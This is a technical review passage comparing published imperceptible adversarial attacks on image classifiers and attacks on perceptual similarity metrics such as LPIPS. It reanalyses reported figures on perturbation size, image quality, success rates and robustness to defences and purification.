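In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used LPIPS to limit the changes an attacker may make. They left out the fitted weights and took the square root of the sum, so their limits are not on the same scale as ordinary LPIPS scores. Their attacks work within a fixed limit, whereas the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues can minimise LPIPS.

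Their first attack, Perceptual PGD (PPGD), is PGD with an LPIPS limit instead of a norm limit. Under an L2 limit, the best small step follows the gradient, but under LPIPS it also depends on how strongly each pixel change affects the network's features. The attack has to estimate this effect at every step.

The second, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

(highest wrong score − right score) − λ · max(0, d − ε)

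where d is the LPIPS distance and ε the limit. The penalty is zero inside the limit. LPA starts with a small λ and multiplies it by ten whenever a run ends outside the limit, for up to five runs. If the image is still outside, a final correction moves it in.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how visible the changes were by showing people pairs of images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asking whether they were the same. People called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table gives the share of pairs they called different for several attacks, and each attack's success rate against a classifier trained to resist it.

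| Attack | Limit | Called "different" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4 levels | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 1,200 (in levels) | 12% | 59.0% |
| PPGD | 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |
| LPA | 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

PPGD's changes were therefore less visible and more successful than those of the two pixel-norm attacks at these settings. Across all the attacks, average LPIPS distance with AlexNet features correlated closely with visibility (r = 0.94). But people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's at the same limit of 0.5. PPGD's changes may have stayed further below the limit, or LPIPS may underestimate how visible LPA's changes are.

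The network used to measure distance also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues ran LPA against one of their own trained classifiers. Its accuracy fell to between 2% and 4% when they measured distance with AlexNet, but it kept 40% to 54% when they used the classifier's own features, even though they had adjusted the limit for the difference in scale. In the second case, the attack has to change the label without much changing the features that determine it.

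### Training against unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training gives much less protection against kinds of attack not seen in training. Laidlaw and colleagues hoped that a broad measure of visibility would cover many kinds at once, so they trained classifiers on images from a faster version of LPA, a method they call perceptual adversarial training (PAT).

They tested it on ImageNet-100, a 100-label subset of ImageNet, against five attacks that PAT had not used: L2, L-infinity, changes to JPEG coefficients, small shifts of pixels, and recolouring. An image counts in the third column only if the classifier classified it correctly under all five.

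| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under all five attacks | Accuracy under LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| PAT, classifier's own features | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

With AlexNet distances, PAT gave twice the protection of L2 training at about the same accuracy on unaltered images. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that equally visible changes of different kinds can have very different L2 norms but tend to have similar LPIPS distances. A norm limit large enough to cover them all would be too large for useful training.

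PAT's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. Using the classifier's own features, it gave 21.9% accuracy under all of the test attacks combined, against 21.4% for training directly on several kinds of attack, and took a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 82.4% for the version using the classifier's own features. LPA itself reduced all of these classifiers to at most 9.8% accuracy on either dataset.

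### AdvINN: exchanging features between two images

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines a learned similarity term with the wavelet approach. Its attack, AdvINN, aims to remove features of the original class, as AdvDrop removes detail, while adding features of the target class.

AdvINN applies the Haar transform to the original image and a target image. A small network then alters the two sets of wavelet values in turn. It multiplies the original's values by numbers computed from the target image and adds other numbers computed the same way, then uses the altered original to change the target's values. Each step is reversible because the numbers can be recomputed from the image that supplied them. An inverse wavelet transform produces the adversarial image and a second, residual image.

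Chen and colleagues summarise the exchange as

adversarial image = original − σ + δ

residual image = target image + σ − δ

where σ is what the original loses and δ is what it gains. This is a simplification. Reversibility guarantees that both inputs can be recovered from both outputs, but because the network multiplies as well as adds, the two images need not keep the same sum.

AdvINN adjusts the network's weights separately for every photograph, which took 321 iterations on average. The loss is designed to give the image the target label while keeping its wavelet values close to the original's (with double weight on the coarse part) and its features in the network VGG-16 close to the original's. No pixel value may change by more than 8 levels. In the best version, the target image starts as plain grey and the attack adjusts it along with the network.

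Chen and colleagues compared AdvINN with earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50. L-infinity is on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Attack | L2 as printed | L-infinity | SSIM | FID | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL | 1.93 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 5.118 | 100% |
| AdvDrop | 18.47 | 0.07 | 0.977 | 9.687 | 100% |
| SSAH | 6.97 | 0.03 | 0.991 | 5.221 | 99.8% |
| AdvINN | 2.66 | 0.03 | 0.996 | 1.594 | 100% |

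AdvINN's LPIPS distance was about a third of PerC-AL's and SSAH's, and its lead on FID was also large. But its loss penalises changes to VGG-16 features, which favours it on both scores because they are computed from network features. PerC-AL had a smaller L2 norm than AdvINN and, on CIFAR-10, a lower FID (1.518 against 2.480).

The conditions were not quite equal. Every attack except SSAH targeted the label the classifier ranked least likely. The paper lists a budget of 8 levels, or 0.03, for all methods, but PerC-AL and AdvDrop clearly exceeded it. The L2 figures are probably squared, as in the SSAH paper.

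FID rose from 1.594 to 6.141 when the attack combined the original and target images directly instead of using the reversible network. Replacing the reversible network with an ordinary convolutional one gave an FID of 4.345 and took 1,800 iterations. Chen and colleagues rely on these scores and on printed examples, though, to judge how visible the changes are to people.

### Fooling the score itself

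Since LPIPS relies on a neural network, an attack can cause it to give misleading distances. The distance may be large for an invisible change, which an attack limited by LPIPS would wrongly reject, or small for a visible change, which the attack would wrongly accept.

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) mainly tested the first kind of failure. It used 12,227 sets from Zhang and colleagues' collection, each containing an original image and two distorted copies. In every set, all the people asked had chosen the same copy as closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu then altered that copy until the score ranked it as farther away than the other. One attack, PGD, could change each pixel value by up to about 4 levels, and a second could change only one pixel. The table covers the sets where the score matched people's choice before the attack.

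| Score | Rankings reversed by PGD | Rankings reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

DISTS is also based on a neural network, yet it resisted PGD slightly better than the L2 norm did, so a learned score is not always easier to fool. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible but did not ask viewers to repeat their choices.

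Images made to fool one similarity score also fooled others. Ghildyal and Liu attacked LPIPS with AlexNet on patches of 64 by 64 pixels, combining small pixel shifts with 20 PGD steps. The resulting images reversed 43% of the rankings that LPIPS with VGG had got right and 26% of those that SSIM had got right. On larger images from another collection, a PGD attack transferred much less well, reversing 11% and 4% respectively.

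The second kind of failure is more worrying for an attack that is supposed to stay invisible. In a reverse experiment, Ghildyal and Liu altered the copy that looked worse, and LPIPS with AlexNet then ranked it as the closer one in 59.9% of cases. The typical change was little more than one level, so the copy presumably still looked worse. An attack that minimises LPIPS could unintentionally exploit the same weakness.

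### Hardened scores

Researchers have tried to make learned scores harder to fool. *E-LPIPS* (2019), by Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, applies random transformations to the images and averages the LPIPS distances, so a perturbation has to work under many transformations at once. Ghazanfari and colleagues instead used adversarial training in *R-LPIPS* (2023). They first showed that changes of at most 0.05 per value on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 levels, could push the ordinary LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all of the ImageNet-100 validation images. They call such changes nearly imperceptible, but people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed L-infinity perturbations of 8 levels in 39% of pairs.

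The same group's *LipSim* (2023) mathematically guarantees a limit on how far a small perturbation can move the score. Its network is built so that its output can never change by more than the L2 norm of the change in the image.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes further training of the image encoder in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The training keeps the encoder's features almost the same when pixel values change by up to 4 levels. The paper then compares several similarity scores on two collections of human choices, NIGHTS and BAPPS. NIGHTS concerns properties such as pose, shape and the number of objects, while BAPPS uses Zhang and colleagues' distorted patches. The attack could change each value of the original image by up to 4 levels.

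| Score | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, a leading ordinary score | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Robust CLIP's resistance came with almost no loss of accuracy on NIGHTS. Its 30.2% on BAPPS is the best result there, but well below the 50% expected from guessing. BAPPS is more relevant to adversarial images than NIGHTS because it tests noise, blur and other fine distortions rather than what a picture shows.

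Hardening may even make a score less suitable as a limit on attacks. Croce and colleagues train the encoder to ignore any change of up to 4 levels, so an attack limited by its features could make such changes, whether in a clear sky or in foliage, with little effect on the score. Most people would miss these changes, judging by the 11% in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, but a score trained to ignore larger changes would become insensitive to some that people can see.

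## Which attack alters the image least when all are run side by side?

No attack alters the image least by every measure. On ResNet-50, SSAH usually has the best FID, PerC-AL changes colours least, and AdvDrop makes the largest changes to pixel values. But the published comparisons ran some attacks at unfavourable settings, and PerC-AL and SSAH often fail on newer classifiers.

### The comparison in the SSAH paper

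Luo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. They compared SSAH with seven earlier attacks and with a version of SSAH that lacks the wavelet penalty. The table gives their results for five of the nine attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | L2 as printed | L-infinity | FID | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 54.97 | 0.03 | 45.51 | 17.41 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.27% | 1.51 | 0.04 | 12.14 | 0.67 |
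| PerC-AL | 98.78% | 4.35 | 0.12 | 11.56 | 1.59 |
| AdvDrop | 99.76% | 14.95 | 0.06 | 11.28 | 5.67 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 0.01 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

SSAH and PerC-AL each score best on the measure they were built to minimise. SSAH has by far the lowest LF, and PerC-AL has the lowest C2, at 90.62, compared with 124.32 for SSAH and 152.51 for Carlini-Wagner. Luo and colleagues give no C2 for AdvDrop. If the photographs measured the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the three C2 values correspond to typical colour differences per pixel of 0.40, 0.56 and 0.68, all below the conventional threshold of 1.

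FID is a more neutral test because none of these attacks minimises it. On ImageNet, SSAH's FID is about a third of PerC-AL's or AdvDrop's. The lead is smaller on CIFAR-100, where SSAH scored 9.20, PerC-AL 12.83 and AdvDrop 15.59. On CIFAR-10, SSAH scored 5.03, PerC-AL 9.58 and AdvDrop 16.34. AdvDrop did clearly worse than PerC-AL on the small CIFAR images but about as well on ImageNet.

PerC-AL's largest single change to a pixel averaged about 31 levels on ImageNet and 54 on CIFAR-100, while SSAH's averaged two or three levels on ImageNet and about eight on CIFAR-100. A change of 54 levels may still be hard to see if it is in the blue channel of a vivid green, but nobody checked where these changes fell.

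SSIM hardly separates the attacks. LinQinLiang's *SSAH-adversarial-attack*, the code page published alongside the paper, lists ImageNet SSIM scores of 0.99 for both PerC-AL and Carlini-Wagner and 1.00 for SSAH. Because the scores are given to only two decimals, the true gap between SSAH and the other two could be anything from almost nothing to 0.015.

### The L2 column

The L2 figures are probably squared norms, as MIM's result indicated. On ImageNet, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack also exceed 12.2, the largest norm that a limit of 8 levels allows, with figures from 26.85 to 71.62. On CIFAR-10, the largest norm allowed is about 1.74, but MIM is listed at 1.90 and AutoAttack at 1.91.

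A different pixel scale doesn't explain the numbers. Classifiers usually receive pixel values divided by each channel's standard deviation, which is a little over 0.22 for ImageNet. On that scale, the maximum would be about 54, still below PGD's figure and far below MIM's 91.78.

The figures are consistent with squared norms. The maximum would then be about 148 for ImageNet and 3.0 for CIFAR-10, and every figure for the attacks with that limit is below the maximum for its dataset. The square roots of the ImageNet figures are 7.4 for PGD, 3.9 for AdvDrop, 2.1 for PerC-AL, 1.3 for SSAH and 1.2 for Carlini-Wagner.

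Squaring exaggerates the differences between attacks. PerC-AL's figure is 2.4 times SSAH's as printed, but about 1.5 times after taking square roots. An average of squares also gives extra weight to the few images an attack alters most, so it can rank two attacks differently from an average of norms.

If LF is squared too, the coarse share of the perturbation is 38% for AdvDrop, 37% for PerC-AL and 44% for Carlini-Wagner, compared with 3% for SSAH and 25% for random noise. AdvDrop's share is surprisingly high for an attack that mostly removes fine detail. This is probably because coarse patterns have much larger coefficients in an ordinary photograph, so rounding can change those coefficients by up to half a step, while it can reduce a fine pattern's small coefficient by no more than the coefficient's own size.

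### Settings that matter

Luo and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with a confidence margin κ of 40, so it had to push each image far past the boundary between labels. SSAH has no such requirement. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, raising κ from 0 to 40 increased PerC-AL's C2 from 26.62 to 115.17.

The handicap seems to have been substantial. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* reports a median L2 norm of 0.57 for Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, averaged over three versions of ResNet-50. Two of those had been adversarially trained, which normally requires larger perturbations. Luo and colleagues report 1.2, about twice as much, for an ordinary ResNet-50. Part of the gap may arise because they used an average rather than a median.

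Even with this handicap, Carlini-Wagner had a smaller L2 than SSAH on ImageNet, 1.51 against 1.81 as printed. The gap was wider in targeted attacks, at 1.85 against 3.38. Luo and colleagues write that SSAH has the lowest norms, which on ImageNet is true of L-infinity but not of L2. SSAH had a much lower FID in both settings, with a targeted score of 6.42 against 12.93 for Carlini-Wagner. A run with κ = 0 would have shown how much of that difference came from the margin.

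PerC-AL also did worse here than in the paper that introduced it. Its C2 of 90.62 is more than three times the 26.62 that Zhao and colleagues reported for untargeted attacks, even though their photographs were larger, which tends to raise C2. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues attacked a different network, Inception v3. Luo and colleagues may also have run a modified version of PerC-AL. They mention using Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01, but the published procedure takes gradient steps of a set length and doesn't need Adam.

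PGD, BIM, MIM and AutoAttack have the opposite problem. They work to a fixed limit of 8 levels, so their high FIDs mainly reflect that limit. AutoAttack also had a lower success rate than PGD within the same limit, 96.97% against 99.98%. This is odd, because AutoAttack combines several strong attacks and is designed to be stronger than PGD.

AdvDrop's targeted results on ImageNet also look doubtful. Its success rate, L2, L-infinity, FID and LF match the untargeted results in every printed digit, and only the running time differs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AdvDrop succeeded less often in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. One of the ImageNet rows is probably a copy of the other.

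### The same attacks on newer classifiers

In *AdvAD*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) introduced another attack and compared it with PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH on 1,000 photographs. They ran each rival attack's published code at its default settings. Besides ResNet-50, they attacked ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network; Swin, a transformer; and VisionMamba, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

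On ResNet-50, PerC-AL had the lowest L2 norm of the three, at 2.05. SSAH had the best SSIM, FID and LPIPS, and AdvDrop was the fastest. PerC-AL's norm is close to 2.09, the square root of the figure Luo and colleagues reported, which is further evidence that they printed squared norms.

The two studies differ, however, on whether PerC-AL or SSAH makes the smaller perturbation. SSAH's L2 norm was about a third smaller than PerC-AL's in tests by Luo and colleagues, who created SSAH, but PerC-AL's was smaller in Li and colleagues' tests. PerC-AL's was also smaller in the AdvINN study by Chen and colleagues, even though PerC-AL had the harder, targeted task there. The L2 figures in that study are again probably squared, and their square roots are 1.4 for PerC-AL, 2.6 for SSAH and 4.3 for AdvDrop.

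Speed results also differ. AdvDrop was the fastest in Li and colleagues' tests, but in Luo and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, SSAH took 38,018 seconds, AdvDrop 48,355 and PerC-AL more than 100,000. Luo and colleagues ran AdvDrop for 150 iterations, while its creators had used 50 for untargeted attacks. If AdvDrop's default setting was close to 50, the number of iterations alone could explain the reversal.

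Success rates differed much more on the newer classifiers. PerC-AL succeeded on only 10.3% of images with ConvNeXt and 6.5% with VisionMamba, where SSAH succeeded on 49.8%. AdvDrop's success rate stayed at about 97% throughout. Li and colleagues gave no error bars, but these gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 97% is uncertain by only about one percentage point either way.

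On VGG-19, an older convolutional network, PerC-AL succeeded on every image and SSAH on 85.5%. PerC-AL was much less reliable than SSAH on another classifier, so age is not the only factor.

### Why PerC-AL and SSAH may have failed

Preserving colours is unlikely to be the reason PerC-AL failed, because the attack does not use colour distance until the image already has a wrong label. In Zhao and colleagues' published settings, the classification steps start with a length of 1, about half the average norm of a finished perturbation on ResNet-50. Dozens of such steps in a useful direction should be more than enough to cross the decision boundary.

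AdvDrop also depends on the classifiers' gradients and almost always succeeded, so the gradients were evidently useful. This suggests that PerC-AL's failures came from the default settings, or from some incompatibility between its code and the newer networks, such as a difference in how they expect pixel values to be scaled. PerC-AL can fool classifiers that are hard to attack. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* reports a success rate of 99.93% for it on ImageNet, averaged over the same three versions of ResNet-50.

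If Li and colleagues' 6.5% success rate includes images that VisionMamba mislabelled before the attack, PerC-AL may have changed hardly any labels. Aydin and colleagues' classifier was wrong on 7.4% of photographs from the 2017 competition even without an attack.

SSAH's weakness is more obvious. It never checks the label, and its feature loss can reach zero before the label changes. At the default margin, the loss reached zero when the adversarial image's similarity to the original was 0.63, in a batch where the most different picture had a similarity of 0.3. If that picture has a similarity of 0.6, the loss reaches zero even earlier, at 0.71. These similarities may be low enough to change the label in ResNet-50 but not in VisionMamba, whose features have a different structure.

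A smaller margin, more iterations or larger steps might therefore raise SSAH's success rate, but they would probably also make its perturbations larger. So its image-quality scores on ResNet-50 can't be used to predict how an equally successful version would score on VisionMamba.

AdvDrop directly targets the probability of the correct label and rounds more coarsely while that probability remains high. This may explain why it needs less adjustment from one classifier to the next. Coarse rounding also causes some errors even without gradients, which could raise AdvDrop's success rate on every network.

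Running an attack at its default settings is a reasonable test of how it performs for someone who downloads the code, but a poor way to find the smallest perturbation it can achieve, because the defaults for PerC-AL and SSAH were chosen for older networks.

### AdvAD

AdvAD uses the step-by-step noise removal of diffusion models. An ordinary diffusion model needs a trained network to estimate the noise, but AdvAD doesn't because it starts by adding known noise to the photograph. If it changed nothing else, removing that noise would return the original photograph.

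At each step, AdvAD uses the gradient of the classifier under attack to slightly change the noise it is about to remove. A second component limits how much these changes can alter each pixel. The known noise cancels out by the end, leaving the original photograph plus the accumulated effect of these small changes.

Li and colleagues found that AdvAD had better image-quality scores than PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH on ResNet-50. Across all four classifiers, it averaged a success rate of 99.9%, an L2 norm of 1.34, a PSNR of 49.74 decibels and an SSIM of 0.9971. The L2 and PSNR figures are consistent, because a norm of 1.34 on a 224 by 224 colour image corresponds to a PSNR of about 49.2 decibels. The reported L2 figures are therefore ordinary norms, and the typical change is a little under one intensity level.

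The AdvAD-X variant makes even smaller changes, but its results apply only to images stored as unrounded decimal numbers, not to ordinary image files. Li and colleagues present it as a test of how far the method can go under ideal conditions. Its scores are not comparable with those of PerC-AL, which rounds its images before checking the label.

It is unclear how much diffusion contributes to AdvAD's results. In another test on ResNet-50, Li and colleagues ran ordinary PGD with steps that shrank during the attack. It succeeded on 99.0% of images, with an L2 norm of 1.17 and an SSIM of 0.9974. Its L2 norm and SSIM were both better than those of PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH, even though this version of PGD has no model of colour, texture or spatial frequency.

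The result also shows that much of the apparent gap between PGD and the perceptual attacks comes from PGD's settings. Luo and colleagues ran PGD with ten steps of one level each, and the square root of the L2 they printed for it is 7.4. Smaller steps gave a norm about six times smaller on the same type of classifier.

A low L2 norm and a high SSIM do not prove that the PGD images look better. PerC-AL is designed to allow larger pixel changes to reduce colour differences, so L2 is the wrong measure of its success. SSIM is a fairer test, but differences in its third decimal place may be too small to notice. The PGD result does show that an attack can score very well on both measures just by taking smaller steps.

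### AdvAD against a tuned older attack

*DASH* tests AdvAD under different conditions. DASH is itself an attack that runs ten existing attacks, most of them based on pixel norms, blends their images, and then repeats the process on the blended image. It learns the blending weights to lower the classifier's confidence in the right label while keeping SSIM high.

Nafi and colleagues, who developed DASH, compared it with seven other attacks. They tried several settings for each of the seven and reported the best results. All the attacks were tested on 1,000 photographs against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. The table shows three of the seven, with SSIM on its usual scale from 0 to 1.

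| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 0.978 | 0.026 | 6.77 | 0.58 |
| AutoAttack | 94.9% | 0.929 | 0.076 | 21.78 | 2.22 |
| AdvAD | 89.2% | 0.713 | 0.195 | 50.14 | 5.61 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack dates from 2016, yet it did better than AdvAD on every measure and was almost ten times faster. It ran with κ = 0, so its images only had to cross the decision boundary. *DASH* concludes that some classical attacks can still be highly effective when properly tuned. The test didn't include PerC-AL, AdvDrop or SSAH, so it doesn't show how they would compare with a well-tuned Carlini-Wagner attack.

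AdvAD's SSIM was 0.713 here, against an average of 0.9971 in the paper that introduced it. Attacks normally have to make larger changes to fool an adversarially trained classifier, so some decline is expected. But AutoAttack, which isn't designed to preserve the image's appearance, kept an SSIM of 0.929 against the same classifier. AdvAD evidently preserves images less well on this classifier than on ordinary ones, at least at the settings used.

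### Errors in the PerC-AL code

Tests that run an attack's published code also reproduce its mistakes. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony and colleagues checked the original PerC-AL code's CIEDE2000 calculation against the colour pairs that Sharma and colleagues had published for testing such code. They found that it gave wrong distances and gradients.

On ImageNet with 1,000 iterations, their own attack reached a median colour distance of 0.63, compared with 3.42 for PerC-AL and 1.39 for a Carlini-Wagner attack that used the colour distance as its penalty. PerC-AL's median had fallen only slightly, from 3.55 at 100 iterations. These figures are far smaller than Zhao and colleagues' C2 values and are presumably on a different scale, so only the ratios are informative.

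The experiment does not separate the effect of the errors from that of the optimiser. Running PerC-AL with a corrected formula would have done so. Still, the more than fivefold gap suggests that PerC-AL's published results overstate how much visible colour change an attack needs.

The errors may also affect the later comparisons. Li and colleagues ran the published code, so PerC-AL followed faulty gradients in their tests unless someone had already corrected the code. Luo and colleagues may have computed their C2 scores with the same faulty code, in which case PerC-AL beat SSAH on a measure that differs from the real CIEDE2000.

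### How failures distort an average

An attack that fails on difficult images can appear to make smaller perturbations when the average covers only its successes. Suppose that 60 of 100 photographs need a perturbation with a norm of 1 to change their label, and the other 40 need a norm of 3. An attack that finds the smallest perturbation for every photograph has an average norm of 1.8. An attack that finds the same perturbations for the 60 easy photographs but fails on the rest has an average of 1.0.

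Averaging over all the images doesn't solve the problem, because the second attack's average falls to 0.6 if it leaves the 40 difficult photographs unaltered. Unaltered photographs distort SSIM, LPIPS and FID in the same way, since each one gets a perfect SSIM and LPIPS score and lowers the FID of the whole set.

Whether image-quality scores cover all images or only successful attacks matters little on ResNet-50, where PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH all succeeded on at least 98% of images in Luo and colleagues' tests. On VisionMamba, however, PerC-AL succeeded on only 6.5% of images. Its scores would describe either that small subset or a set consisting mostly of failures, and neither could be compared fairly with AdvDrop's.

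Rony and colleagues used medians, which handle failures better if each failure counts as an infinitely large perturbation. In the example, both attacks then have a median of 1, because they do equally well on the easier half of the photographs. An attack that succeeds on fewer than half of the images has no finite median. Rony and colleagues left the entry blank for the Carlini-Wagner attack on handwritten digits, because it fooled one of the four classifiers only 3% of the time.

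They also plotted the share of images that each classifier still labels correctly as the permitted perturbation grows. The curve shows how often an attack succeeds and how large a change it needs. To compare speed, they counted each attack's forward and backward passes through the network, since this number does not depend on the hardware or on how efficient the code is. 1,000 iterations of PerC-AL take 2,001 forward and 1,000 backward passes, whereas their own attack takes 1,000 of each.

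## Do these attacks survive defences and a change of classifier?

Small changes to an image are easy to undo. Before the image reaches the classifier, it may go through JPEG compression or through purification, which tries to remove any perturbation. The classifier may have had adversarial training, or it may be a different network from the one the attacker used, in which case the attack has to transfer. The papers that introduced PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH all report successes against some of these obstacles, but each paper used different defences and often compared attacks that made changes of different sizes. In a later test of all three on the same photographs, AdvDrop survived purification best and SSAH worst.

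### PerC-AL under compression and on other networks

Zhao and colleagues took images that fooled Inception v3 with a confidence margin κ of 20 or 40 and applied either JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels. PerC-AL's images consistently kept their wrong labels more often than DDN's, and PerC-C&W's more often than Carlini-Wagner's. The larger margin generally helped. I-FGSM's images survived better still, but the attack changes nearly every pixel and produced by far the largest colour differences.

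PerC-AL's advantage over DDN probably comes from its larger pixel changes, which are harder to erase. Using colour distance is meant to allow these larger changes without making them more visible, so the benefit is real only if colour distance is a good guide to visibility.

PerC-AL's images rarely fooled networks other than the one they were made to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on 767 photographs that Inception v3 and three other networks all labelled correctly. The table shows how often each attack fooled the other three networks at κ = 40.

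| Attack | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 6.3% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| DDN | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| PerC-C&W | 4.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| PerC-AL | 4.3% | 7.2% | 2.4% |

At κ = 20, PerC-AL's rates were between 1.2% and 4.8%, and the lowest represents nine photographs. At κ = 40, its largest lead over DDN, on VGG-16, was only about a dozen photographs.

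### AdvDrop under JPEG and filtering

Duan and colleagues argue that AdvDrop is hard to defend against because denoising removes added noise, whereas AdvDrop removes detail. Further compression might even worsen the damage. This is plausible for JPEG, which rounds the same kind of coefficients. If JPEG's blocks line up with AdvDrop's, a coefficient that AdvDrop has set to zero stays at zero.

They tested four ways of processing the images. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and pixel deflection replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. They also tried rounding to 6 bits per channel and JPEG compression at quality 30. To test transfer, they gave images made against an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one. The table gives success rates for four of the attacks.

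| Defence | PGD, L-infinity | PGD, L2 | Carlini-Wagner | AdvDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 84.30% | 100% |
| Median filter | 90.65% | 90.3% | 88.80% | 95.35% |
| 6-bit colour | 70.50% | 62.8% | 26.00% | 82.60% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 62.50% | 27.6% | 21.70% | 80.00% |
| Pixel deflection | 85.10% | 64.1% | 12.60% | 95.65% |
| Adversarially trained network | 41.60% | 43.00% | 43.00% | 44.50% |

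AdvDrop has the highest success rate in every row with a defence, but two of those rows are weak evidence of how well the attacks work. Carlini-Wagner's success rate rose after the median filter, so the filter itself probably caused many errors. Against the adversarially trained network, every attack had nearly the same success rate, between 42% and 45%. Such networks also mislabel many unaltered ImageNet photographs, which may account for much of that rate.

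The 6-bit row is more informative. ResNet-50 still labelled 99.90% of unaltered images correctly at that depth, so AdvDrop's lead there must come from its perturbations. But the perturbations were not matched in size. AdvDrop ran with its loosest limit, 100, while the L-infinity attacks could change each value by only 4 levels and Carlini-Wagner is designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. AdvDrop may lead by 80.00% to 62.50% under JPEG only because it changed the images more.

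Duan and colleagues also varied the JPEG quality. Compression restored the right label for fewer than 30% of AdvDrop's images at every setting. They write that quality 30 restored the right label for most of PGD's images. That fits the table's result for the L2 version of PGD but not for the L-infinity version, which still succeeded on 62.50% of images.

### SSAH against trained defences

Luo and colleagues tested attacks on two kinds of adversarially trained classifier. The first uses feature scattering, which makes training images by disturbing the features of a whole batch without using their labels. The second uses TRADES, which adds a term to the training loss to balance accuracy on ordinary images against resistance to attack. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

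| Attack | Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering, CIFAR-100 | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.98% | 74.11% | 84.92% | 56.94% |
| PerC-AL | 89.80% | 74.00% | 84.70% | 56.90% |
| AdvDrop | 70.26% | 40.83% | 84.42% | 56.37% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 60.60% | 25.04% | 81.24% | 48.51% |
| SSAH | 60.43% | 4.85% | 78.68% | 49.23% |

The fall from 74.11% to 4.85% is an exception. SSAH did only slightly better than Carlini-Wagner against feature scattering on CIFAR-10, and slightly worse against TRADES on CIFAR-100. It lowered the accuracy of the TRADES classifiers by only six to eight percentage points. The 4.85% may therefore reflect a weakness in that one defended classifier more than a general strength of SSAH.

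PerC-AL had almost no effect against the defences, which is odd for a white-box attack that nearly always fooled the undefended CIFAR classifiers. The test probably put it at a disadvantage, because Luo and colleagues limited each pixel change to 8 levels. Without defences, PerC-AL's and AdvDrop's largest changes had been well above that limit on average, while SSAH's had not exceeded it. The limit therefore ruled out the large changes that PerC-AL relies on but barely affected SSAH.

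### Purification: the three attacks side by side

Li and colleagues ran PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH on the same 1,000 photographs, along with their own attack, AdvAD, which builds up its perturbation in many small steps. They made the adversarial images to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, then purified them with NRP (a network trained to remove perturbations), DS (another purifier) and diffusion purification. The last method adds random noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation.

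| Attack | L2 norm before purification | NRP | DS | Diffusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 3.17 | 50.2% | 30.1% | 37.1% | 39.1% |
| PerC-AL | 2.05 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| SSAH | 2.65 | 25.6% | 28.0% | 11.0% | 21.5% |
| AdvAD | 1.06 | 51.5% | 29.5% | 31.2% | 37.4% |
| AdvAD-X | 0.34 | 13.4% | 27.6% | 10.2% | 17.1% |

AdvAD-X, the variant that makes extremely small changes, is a useful baseline. Its images are so close to the originals that most errors left after purification probably come from the classifier itself or from damage done by the purifier. Under DS, all the attacks are within three percentage points of AdvAD-X, so that column hardly distinguishes them.

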